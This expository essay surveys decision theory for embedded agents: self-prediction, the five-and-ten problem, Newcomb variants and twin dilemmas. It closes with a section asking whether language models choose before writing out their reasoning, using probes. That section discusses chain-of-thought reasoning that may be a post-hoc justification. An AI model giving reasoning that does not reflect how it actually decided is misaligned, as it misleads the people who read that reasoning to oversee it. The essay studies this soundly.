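Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his own argument, which uses a form of the weak thesis as a premise. Applied to the easy request, it runs as follows:

1. An option is available to an agent only if the agent regards taking it as a serious possibility.
2. If the agent has probabilities for its options and uses them to calculate expected values, they equal its betting rates.
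3. Someone offers the agent a bet on answering that pays 1 and costs 0.95. Answering with the bet is worth 1.05, answering without it 1, calling without it 0.8 and calling with it −0.15. At any price up to 1, answering with the bet is at least as good as anything else, so the agent's betting rate for answering is 1.
4. The agent is therefore certain that it will answer, and calling is not an available option.
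5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so irrational options are never available and principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable and avoids it by giving up the agent's probabilities for its options. He doesn't claim that having them is incoherent. An agent could have them without using them to calculate expected values, but he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation in that case.

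Rabinowicz disputes the third step, arguing that an agent's willingness to answer and bet doesn't show that it would take the bet when considering the bet separately. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will change lanes, she shouldn't be willing to accelerate. Levi replies that his agent controls the whole combination of answering and betting, so it has no such doubt. He adds that an agent considering the bet separately is no longer deliberating about whether to answer.

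The reply supports the third step but weakens the link between betting rates and probabilities. Levi's agent would pay the full payout for the bet because it can make sure of winning, so the price shows which option it prefers. Levi agrees that this betting rate doesn't reveal a degree of belief. The betting arguments therefore show that ordinary bets can't measure an agent's forecast of its present choice, but they don't establish whether it has one.

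### What use would the forecast be?

Spohn argues more simply that an agent chooses the option it likes best, however probable that option is, so the probabilities play no role in the choice and there is no reason to attribute them to the agent.

Rabinowicz replies that something useless need not be harmful. If the agent had good evidence yesterday that it would call today, it doesn't lose that evidence by starting to deliberate. A forecast could also save effort, since the agent needn't think for long about an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. Forecasts may also explain why some choices are unstable. Suppose choosing either A or B is evidence that the other would be better. As the agent leans towards A, it grows more confident that it will choose A, and therefore that B is better, so it starts to lean towards B. Alan Hájek suggests many other roles for forecasts in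 *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). According to Vavova, he also thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

The philosopher James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, agrees with Spohn that these probabilities can't justify a choice. He says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks the probabilities help to explain how a choice comes about. Like Spohn, he separates the decision to do A from A itself. An agent that controls A is certain that it will do A if it decides to, so assigning a probability to the decision also gives it a probability for the action. As A looks increasingly better than the alternatives, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on A, and when it becomes certain, it has decided.

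This looks like wishful thinking, since the agent changes its belief without learning anything new about what it is likely to do. Joyce replies that the belief is self-fulfilling, because being certain that it will decide on A makes the agent decide on A. The belief produces the evidence for its own truth, so the agent may ignore any earlier evidence about its choice.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs that rest on ordinary evidence, while Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Neither thinks an agent decides what to do by checking what it usually does. Liu and Price compare this with how people answer when asked whether they believe it is raining: they consider the weather, not their own minds. They also point out that an agent could carry a digital assistant that estimates the agent's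 next action from its history. Whether the agent then has a probability for that action depends on whether we count the assistant as part of the agent.

A tool-calling program can easily include such an assistant by keeping a running count of its past calls. An engineer can check whether the program uses this count to predict the outcome of each option without settling the question of ownership. The program needs the count if it conditions on its own choice, but not if it uses truncation.

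### Plans and self-predictions

Spohn raises two doubts about his own principles, one of which comes from planning. Suppose the tool-calling agent decides on Monday that on Tuesday it will call the tool only when a request needs a lookup. It has then restored the arrow from L to D that truncation deleted, and it can now assign a probability of 0.4 to calling the tool on a given request.

An agent can carry out a conditional plan only if it will know, when it acts, which condition holds. In Spohn's example, he has lost his glasses, and the fastest plan would be to look in the fridge if he left them there and in his office if he left them there instead. He can't follow this plan because he doesn't know where he left them. Spohn argues that an agent will always know its own state of mind when it acts, so he makes a decision node the only parent of each action.

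Spohn's other reason for doubt is that an agent can predict other people's actions from their beliefs and desires, and it knows far more about itself than about anyone else. For example, Spohn can predict that he will brush his teeth tonight. If he controls this habit rationally, his prediction depends on predicting what he will decide, so the model again needs a decision node.

A model with decision nodes can contain probabilities for all the agent's actions. But to make its current decision, the agent uses a smaller model, which leaves out the node for that decision and any arrows into the actions that the decision settles. The smaller model has no probabilities for those actions, so both principles still hold for them. Later actions keep their decision nodes and probabilities. While the agent handles one request, it can use the figure of 0.4 for the next request but not for this one.

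The larger model adds only the agent's knowledge of its present state of mind and what follows from it, which may include what the agent is about to do. Spohn argues that this extra knowledge does not affect the choice. The agent can then predict its choice, as Rabinowicz wants, without using the prediction to compare the options. This works only if the agent keeps the two models separate, which a program that reasons about the whole world, including its own source code, may fail to do.

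### The five-and-ten problem

In their 2019 paper *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of their examples is a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its surroundings. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with:

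- U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10.
- A = 5 if the program finds a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten, and otherwise A = 10.

The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it searches for long enough, it finds one and takes the five, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

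The reason is the way logic treats "if". In the program's proof system, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is false only when A is 10 and U is something other than 0. If A is 5, the sentence is true, as is every other sentence that begins "if A = 10". Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0":

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the program searches for long enough, it will find a proof that favours the five, and it will take the five.
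2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can establish this by analysing the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

P therefore has a proof, and the program takes the five, even if it thinks for longer. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although it contains no logical error. The program rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it leads to nothing, but that statement is true only because the program rejects the ten.

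A causal modeller would get the right answer by intervening. Under do(A = 10), she replaces the line for A and keeps the line for U, so U = 10. The program goes wrong because it keeps the line for A, its own decision rule, when working out what would happen if it took the ten. So Rabinowicz's claim that self-predictions do no harm holds only if the agent does not use them to work out what would result from its options.

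Conditioning doesn't solve the problem either. If the program assigns probability 1 to taking the five, the probability of U = 10 given A = 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Liu and Price mention that the philosopher Frank Ramsey thought one could have a conditional probability without a probability for the condition. This removes the division by zero but doesn't determine what the conditional probability should be.

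### Remedies and their limits

The program could look for proofs about both bills, shortest first, and take whichever bill has the higher payoff according to the first proofs it finds. In this simple world, it would soon prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. But in a world that is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it relies mainly on the program's own code. The program may then find the spurious proof first.

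The program could also be made slightly uncertain about what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Every option then has a probability above zero, so the program can condition on each one. But it would judge the unlikely options by what happens when its hardware fails. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Damaged circuits would cause other harm as well, so the agent concludes that going right is bad and keeps going left.

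A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it learns what each one leads to. One way is to have it switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a similar agent, which acts contrary to any prediction of what it will do, including its own. The post argues that full information about an agent and its situation may therefore not be enough to predict its action, even if it never chooses at random.

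An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from this kind of exploration, because an action may have different effects when nobody can predict it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. If the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

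The modeller replaces the line for A, which requires knowing which line to replace. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes the problem has already divided the world into the agent and everything else. A program that has only a description of the whole world must find itself in that description. This is easy when the description has only two lines. If the world also contains a copy of the program, or a second program that has predicted its choice, the first program must work out whether to change the lines for those too.

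## Should a deliberating agent treat itself as setting its action, its decision or its policy?

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice that someone has already predicted. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already forecast what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not which forecast the predictor made.

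The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about it. One is that an agent that takes both boxes will most likely find the opaque one empty, so it should take only the opaque box. The other is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the agent gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

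People rarely meet anyone who can predict them this well. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to face such situations often, because others can copy or inspect the code and weights that determine what a system does.

### What is each option worth?

Suppose the agent has a policy, which here is just a rule to take one box or a rule to take both, and always follows it. The predictor has studied the agent and bases its forecast on this policy. The policy then affects the money by two routes:

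- policy → prediction → money
- policy → action → money

The agent can calculate the value of its options by conditioning on the action. If it takes one box, that is strong evidence that its policy was to take one box and that the predictor foresaw this:

- E[money | one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- E[money | both boxes] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The agent can instead intervene on its action. This cuts the arrow from the policy to the action, so the action carries no information about the prediction. Let m be the probability that the million is there, whatever the agent now does. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000m dollars in expectation, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more.

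Or it can intervene on the policy. The prediction is downstream of the policy, so it changes too.

| How the agent calculates | One box (dollars) | Both boxes (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the action | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| do(action) | 1,000,000m | 1,000,000m + 1,000 |
| do(policy) | 990,000 | 11,000 |

If the agent conditions on its action or intervenes on its policy, taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. If the agent intervenes on its action, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff, however accurate the predictor is.

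Each calculation belongs to a theory of rational choice. MacDermott and colleagues write them as follows:

- evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]
- causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- functional decision theory: E[U | do(M_D = r)]

Obs is what the agent has observed, and D is the action of taking one box or both, although it is called the decision. M_D is the mechanism node for D, and r is a decision rule.

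MacDermott and colleagues propose their own formula for functional decision theory. The theory comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), in which the agent intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves, while a causal decision theorist intervenes on a physical fact about how her body behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent picks the best output for what it currently observes, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' agent picks a whole rule. The two versions agree in Newcomb's problem because the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction.

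The value of a policy depends on what the predictor looks at. A commenter on a forum post about these theories imagines a predictor that checks only whether an agent has a red or a blue dot on its forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental dysfunction that makes them take one box, while everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and has so far taken both. This predictor has an excellent record too. But changing an agent's policy wouldn't change its dot, so under do(policy) taking both boxes is again better by 1,000 dollars.

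### The case for two boxes

The two-boxer's main argument is that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done. If the million is there, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, the agent gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

One might suspect that this depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them by whether the prediction is right:

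| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Now neither option is better in both columns, but the agent's action helps determine which column applies. If the predictor forecast one box, the forecast is right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. With m again the probability of that forecast, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m dollars and taking both is worth 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) dollars, which is still 1,000 dollars more.

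MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could confirm this figure. An experimenter finds agents similar to the one deliberating, randomly assigns them actions and records their payoffs. The predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. If it filled the opaque box for 60 percent of these agents, those told to take only the opaque box would average 600,000 dollars and those told to take both would average 601,000.

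The usual reply to two-boxers is "Why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper on the problem. One-boxers almost always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers almost never do. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A two-boxer who finds 1,000 dollars couldn't have got more by acting differently, since the opaque box was empty. A one-boxer with a million has left 1,000 dollars behind. The encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Howard Sobel held that this is true even if the predictor is certain to be right.

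Causal decision theorists can also agree that an agent should prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to take one box, since that disposition earns the million. But they maintain that acting on it once the boxes are in place is still irrational. They therefore accept all three rows of the first table above and disagree only about which row should guide an agent already facing the boxes.

It is also not obvious that getting rich in Newcomb's problem supports a rival to causal decision theory. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that it doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory, because that theory's success doesn't generalize. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that, in the concrete version of the problem it considers, any force the argument from riches has against causal decision theory applies equally to functional decision theory.

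The same paper leads up to Newcomb's problem in steps and invites one-boxers to say where they disagree with causal decision theory:

1. A lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke.
2. The lesion affects the rule people use to make decisions, instead of their desires.
3. A predictor fills or empties the opaque box, but makes the same prediction for everyone.
4. The predictor makes a separate prediction for each agent.

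The paper reports that everyone seems to accept causal decision theory's advice to smoke in the first problem. An agent that intervenes on its own policy has a reason to follow causal decision theory until the fourth and last problem. Its policy doesn't cause the lesion and has little or no influence on a prediction about everybody. Changing the agent's policy changes what the predictor does only in the fourth problem.

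### A decision that causes the prediction

According to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the view that one must take both boxes reflects a "core commitment" of causal decision theory. Spohn held this view from 1976 but later found the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying". He now argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up their theory.

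His argument uses the separate decision node of his reflexive decision graphs. Suppose the agent decides before the predictor makes its forecast, and the forecast depends on this decision:

- decision → prediction → money
- decision → action → money

Every arrow represents ordinary causation forwards in time. If the predictor correctly predicts 99 percent of decisions of each kind, deciding on one box has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for deciding on both. An agent that cares only about the effects of its decision should therefore decide on one box and then take it.

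Causal decision theorists usually draw Newcomb's problem without a decision node, and with no arrow between the action and the prediction. Spohn has to explain how his graph relates to theirs. He removes the decision node by a procedure he calls truncated reduction:

1. Delete the decision node, and draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects.
2. Draw an arrow from the action to each of the decision's other effects.
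3. Delete every arrow that ends at the action.

In Newcomb's problem, the decision's only other effect is the prediction, so the result is:

- action → prediction → money
- action → money

The arrow from the action to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", runs backwards in time. As before, he takes such an arrow to represent a common cause that the graph leaves out, not backward causation.

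The second step is the controversial one. When Spohn removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, he draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the action, and the third step would delete it. The graph would then show no connection between the prediction and the action, even though both depend on what the agent decides. If the prediction came after the action, the arrow would run the other way and survive. Spohn sees no reason why timing should make this difference, since the decision causes both effects either way. He therefore always draws the arrow from the action to the prediction.

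The shadow arrow gives the right answer only when the action changes because the decision does. Suppose the agent has decided on one box, and a friend then pushes both boxes into its arms. The predictor has probably filled the opaque box, so the agent can expect 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 dollars. The reduced graph would give 11,000 dollars for this intervention if it were read as an ordinary causal graph. The agent can therefore use the reduced graph to decide, but not to predict the effect of an override, and the same is true of the single square in the scheduler example.

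### Eells's graph

The philosopher Ellery Eells also gave the decision its own node, in 1982, but he concluded that the agent should take both boxes. His reasoning, as Spohn presents it, begins with the correlation between action and prediction. Neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. It might be a gene or something in the agent's childhood that the predictor has studied. Eells's graph is:

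- common cause → prediction → money
- common cause → decision → action → money

The common cause can influence the action only through the agent's state of mind, which the agent knows by introspection. This knowledge "screens off" the evidence that taking one box rather than two would otherwise have provided about the common cause and the prediction. If r is the probability that the million is there, given everything the agent knows about its beliefs and desires, then taking one box is worth 1,000,000r dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000r + 1,000 dollars.

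Eells defended evidential decision theory. He argued that an agent that conditions on its action will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it also conditions on what it knows about itself. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

The defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. The encyclopedia describes objections from Lewis and John Pollock that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires or don't choose according to them. Paul Horwich adds that an agent may know what it believes and wants without knowing how these produce its choice, so it could still learn something new from choosing. Simon Huttegger, who develops a version of the defence, notes that it can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. When the agent is a program, a predictor that can run a copy of it will often know more.

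If we changed the decision and left the common cause alone, the prediction would change in Spohn's graph but not in Eells's. Spohn's graph therefore suits a predictor that reads a choice stored in a program's memory, while Eells's suits one that relies only on how the program was trained, with the training as the common cause.

Screening off could cause trouble in Spohn's graph as well. An agent that knows its decision learns nothing about the prediction from its action, because the decision is the only connection between them. If it conditioned on its decision and then compared actions, it would again prefer taking both boxes. Spohn avoids this because his agent compares its options in the smaller model, which leaves out its knowledge of its own state of mind. Unlike Eells's agent, which observes its state of mind, Spohn's agent treats its decision as still to be made.

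### Had the agent already decided?

Spohn's argument works only if the decision comes before the prediction. In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears the offer in time to decide before the scanner takes its reading. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has made its prediction. A decision made then has no effect on the prediction, so taking both boxes earns the agent 1,000 dollars more.

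Spohn replies that an agent who starts to deliberate in front of the boxes may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and may find this out by deliberating. The predictor would then have based its forecast on the agent's consistent rationality. Spohn compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having considered the question. He admits that it sounds strange to have decided about something one has never thought about, and calls this the "weak part" of his account.

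The comparison shows that a mind can be ready to give an answer before anyone asks the question, but not that it has already reached the answer. A student who would solve an equation correctly if she saw it hasn't yet solved it. Similarly, an agent that would settle on one box after thinking about the problem hasn't settled on anything before it starts to think. At the time of the prediction, it has only its policy, which is its way of making decisions. Spohn's argument therefore succeeds for an agent that has considered the problem and made up its mind beforehand. For any other agent, the common cause has to be the policy.

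In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett makes the policy the common cause from the start. The policy node has values such as "be the kind of agent that takes one box in this problem", and the agent chooses the value with the best causal effects. Barnett believes his theory is equivalent to Spohn's but easier to apply, because Spohn's decision node ranges over whole states of mind.

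He intervenes on the policy rather than conditioning on it because of cases like the smoking lesion. A policy of smoking is evidence of a lesion but doesn't cause one, so an agent that conditions on its policy may refuse to smoke for no good reason, whereas an agent that intervenes on it will smoke.

### Can an agent choose its policy in front of the boxes?

A two-boxer will object that the policy is in the past too. If the predictor read the agent's source code last week, the agent cannot now change what that code was, just as it cannot change what is in the box.

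Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a person, it is some collection of neurons. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe would determine the agent's policy but wouldn't implement it, so this definition doesn't place the node at the beginning of the universe. Barnett also doesn't want to say that an agent controls the programmer who wrote its code.

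The definition still leaves hard cases. Someone could argue that a lesion that influences whether an agent smokes is part of the agent's policy. The agent would then treat itself as choosing whether to have the lesion, and would refuse to smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but he finds it "worryingly arbitrary" where to draw the line in general.

The timing of the node matters in a problem that Barnett takes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's source code. She can release a virus that costs her and the agent 150 dollars each, unless the agent pays her 100 dollars to deactivate it. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she obtains the code but before she decides, the agent can modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay, and she knows that it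 can.

An agent that intervenes on its action treats the probability of an attack, p, as fixed. It expects to lose 150p dollars if it modifies itself and 100p if it doesn't, so it leaves itself as it is. The researcher can work this out from the code, and she attacks. Soares and Fallenstein claim that a causal agent that chooses its policy does no better, because the researcher already has her copy and nothing the agent does now can affect it. Barnett replies that the policy is the original code, which produces both the copy and the agent's later behaviour. An agent that chooses the best policy for that code will refuse, and the researcher won't attack it.

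Barnett considers it incoherent to say that the agent's choice will match its original code but that the agent has no influence over that code. A two-boxer can accept the match and deny the influence, since an effect can match its cause without controlling it. The way programs work supports the two-boxer on this point. A program that calculates the value of do(policy) and acts on the answer doesn't rewrite its earlier code, because that code is what makes it do the calculation. A predictor who read the code could foresee the calculation and its result, and would have filled the box.

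Such a program still gets the million 99 percent of the time. A programmer who writes the code before the prediction can set the policy, and she should give the agent a procedure that leads it to take one box. Causal decision theorists can agree with her, as they do about acquiring a disposition. The remaining disagreement is over whether the agent in front of the boxes should reason as if it could set its policy, even though it can't.

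### When the agent can see the million

This kind of reasoning is harder to defend if the opaque box is made transparent too. The predictor now fills that box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box upon seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees the million inside.

An evidential decision theorist now takes both boxes, because she can see what the predictor did and her action gives her no further evidence about it. A causal decision theorist also takes both. (MacDermott and colleagues write in one sentence that he takes one box, but this is a slip, since their formula and their table of results both give two.) Functional decision theory's formula contains no observation, so an agent that follows it evaluates each rule as if it didn't yet know what was in the box, and it takes one box.

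Over many such problems, agents that take both boxes average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars, because the second box is rarely full. If they could bind themselves in advance to take only the second box whenever it is full, they would average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars, since they could still take the 1,000 dollars when it is empty. Evidential decision theorists do no better here than causal decision theorists, although they did better in the original problem.

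MacDermott and colleagues call an agent "updateless" if it chooses a whole rule and ignores what it has observed when comparing rules. Both parts are necessary. An agent that chose a rule but took into account that the box was full would still take both boxes. An updateless agent still uses its observations when it acts, because its rule specifies what to do after each one.

The predictor in this version has to respond to the agent's rule, not just its action. Suppose it filled the second box whenever it expected the agent to take one box. An agent could then follow the rule "take one box only if the second box is empty", which would make either prediction wrong. The graph would contain a loop, because the prediction and the action would depend on each other. A prediction that depends on the rule creates no loop, because the rule is settled before the agent sees anything.

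Ignoring observations can also look foolish. In Barnett's version of a well-known example, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for 5 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives the agent 1,000,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the 5 dollars. An agent that takes the result into account refuses, because paying loses 5 dollars and refusing loses nothing. An updateless agent ignores the result and pays, because it values a policy of paying at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,997.50 dollars and a policy of refusing at 0.

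Barnett thinks the agent should pay, but he concedes that he has no compelling argument for this case. He relies instead on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver stranded in the desert promises a passing stranger a large reward for taking him home. The driver can't lie convincingly, so the stranger will help only if the driver really will pay. If the driver would see no further reason to pay once home, the stranger leaves him in the desert. Barnett's agent would ignore the fact that it was already home and keep its promise, so the stranger rescues it.

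### Twins

In the cases so far, a policy has influenced the prediction by an ordinary physical route. In the twin prisoner's dilemma there may be no such route. Two agents must each cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents run identical source code, and each knows this. They know the code will give them both the same policy, but they can find out what that policy is only by deciding.

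Conditioning on the action favours cooperation. If one agent cooperates, so does its twin, and it gets 2. If it defects, it gets 1.

Intervening on the action favours defection. If the twin cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, which is always 1 more. As Soares and Fallenstein explain, the intervention changes one agent's action and leaves the other's unchanged.

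Intervening on the policy doesn't give an agent a causal reason to cooperate with its twin if the policy is a physical state of one machine. The shared source code causes each twin's policy, but neither policy causes the other. The agent still expects a payoff 1 higher from a policy of defecting than from one of cooperating, just as it does when it compares the acts. To cooperate for causal reasons, it must treat itself as setting something that determines both policies.

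In a forum post from 2009, *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon had already set out the choice between these options. An agent that uses a causal graph to compare its options has to pick a node on which to intervene, and she described three:

- its action;
- its "innards", the physical circuitry between what it senses and what it does;
- the output of the mathematical algorithm that it is running.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that intervenes on its action takes both boxes. One that intervenes on its innards takes one box, because the predictor scanned them. One that intervenes on its algorithm's output also takes one box, because the predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma where the other player can't scan the agent, an agent that intervenes on its innards defects, because they don't affect what the other player does. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm's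 output cooperates if it thinks the other player is likely enough to run the same algorithm.

A commenter asked what a graph with both innards and algorithm would look like. The suggested answer was a chain from the algorithm to the innards to the action. The arrow from the algorithm to the innards doesn't represent ordinary physical causation, because an algorithm in this sense is a mathematical object with no location. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with such arrows a logical-causal model. In their model of the twins, intervening on one agent's policy changes what the source code produces wherever it runs, so the twin's policy changes too. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

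Their table of results shows that ignoring observations and using logical causation have separate effects:

| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its action | one box | two boxes | cooperates |
| Intervenes on its action | two boxes | two boxes | defects |
| Conditions on its policy | one box | one box | cooperates |
| Intervenes on its policy, physically | one box | one box | defects |
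| Intervenes on its policy, logically | one box | one box | cooperates |

The agents that consider their policies ignore their observations. Logical causation matters only for the twins, because in both versions of Newcomb's problem the physical effects of the policy are enough to favour taking one box.

Barnett uses physical causation alone, and he argues that the story of the twins is incomplete until we know how they came to run the same code. In one version, a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students implement it. The writing on the whiteboard is then the policy node, because it is the earliest specification of the algorithm. It causes both agents' actions, so each should cooperate. In another version, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm independently. Each agent's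 policy then begins with its own designer, so each should defect. On the logical view, the history doesn't matter, because the two agents run the same algorithm in both versions.

### Can one intervene on a computation?

To use a causal model, we must be able to say what it means to measure each variable and to intervene on it. For physical policies, MacDermott and colleagues can describe an experiment that assigns decision rules to agents at random and records the results. They know of no such experiment for logical interventions. We can often imagine a program's code producing a different output everywhere it runs, but nobody has a formal theory of what else would then be different. Functional decision theory therefore has "an epistemic problem", because MacDermott and colleagues can't say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what it needs to know.

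In ordinary logic, anything follows from the false supposition that a program outputs "cooperate" when it in fact outputs "defect". The same difficulty led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the five. The theory needs another principle to determine which facts change along with the output and which stay the same.

The answer seems obvious for an exact copy of the program, but much less so for a program with different code that happens to give the same outputs. One commenter on Salamon's post points out that we may be unable to tell whether two programs always give the same results. He suggests comparing the two physical processes instead, as we might compare two similar plants without supposing that both are instances of an ideal plant. Another commenter replies that a decision theory based on abstract computations seems to work, "at least on simple toy problems".

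When the twins are copies of one file, an engineer can edit that file before anyone copies it. This is an ordinary physical intervention on the cause of both policies, and it shows that each twin earns 2 if the code cooperates and 1 if it defects. The engineer doesn't need to suppose that a computation has an output other than its real one, because she replaces it with a different computation.

She can't do this for two programs that different people wrote independently, but she could still observe how often such programs choose alike and condition on the policy. MacDermott and colleagues think this is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as badly defined. But in those cases a correlation has a cause that the agent's choice doesn't affect, and the same may be true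 of two independently written programs. If they behave alike only because their programmers read the same textbook, editing one won't change the other.

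## Does a language model choose before it writes out its reasoning?

In the tool-call example, the agent's decision was one line of a hand-written causal model, but a language model has no such line. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer or call a tool. If a model writes three paragraphs about whether a request needs a lookup and then calls its lookup tool, it may have chosen to make the call in the third paragraph or before it wrote the first.

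The two possibilities have different graphs. If the model decides while it reasons, the graph is a chain:

- request → reasoning → decision → action

If it decides beforehand, the decision has two effects:

- request → decision → action
- decision → reasoning

In the second graph, the reasoning is a side effect of the decision, like the capacity that the scheduler reserved. Someone who reads it to find out why the model called the tool is reading a justification for a choice the model had already made. In intermediate cases, the model leans towards a call at the start but can still choose differently.

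### What would count as finding the decision?

A neural network has a very detailed causal graph. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer below at that token and at earlier ones. An engineer can record or overwrite any of these numbers. But none of them is labelled "decision", and if the network has a decision state, it is probably a pattern across many activations.

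A state of the network can be the decision only if it comes before the action, it predicts the action, and changing it changes the action. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the last two conditions to test whether a model has fixed its answer before reasoning. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

The tool-call example shows why the three requirements aren't sufficient. L, whether the request needs a lookup, meets all three because it comes before the call, predicts it, and affects it when changed. But L is a fact about the request rather than a decision. A network that chooses well has to represent such facts somewhere, so a researcher who finds a state that meets the requirements may have found the network's representation of L instead of its decision.

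She could separate the two by raising the cost of a call to 1.2 and telling the model. A model that responds to the cost would still distinguish the requests that need a lookup, but it would stop calling the tool. A state that represents L would therefore stay the same, while a decision state would change.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude plans rhyme words before it finishes a line of poetry. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues cite this result in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) and ask whether models also choose their actions in advance. A model plans a rhyme only a line ahead, but it may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it calls a tool.

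### How probes and steering work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. To build one for tool calls, a researcher runs the model on many requests. For each request, she records the list of activations x at one layer and one token, and notes whether the model went on to call a tool. She then looks for a list of weights w that makes the formula

P(call) = σ(w · x)

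fit these records as well as possible. Here w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. She tests the probe on requests that she didn't use to find the weights.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen request that led to a call above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when one action is rare. If a model acts on 13 percent of occasions, a probe that always predicts inaction is right 87 percent of the time, even though it can't distinguish the occasions when the model acts from those when it doesn't.

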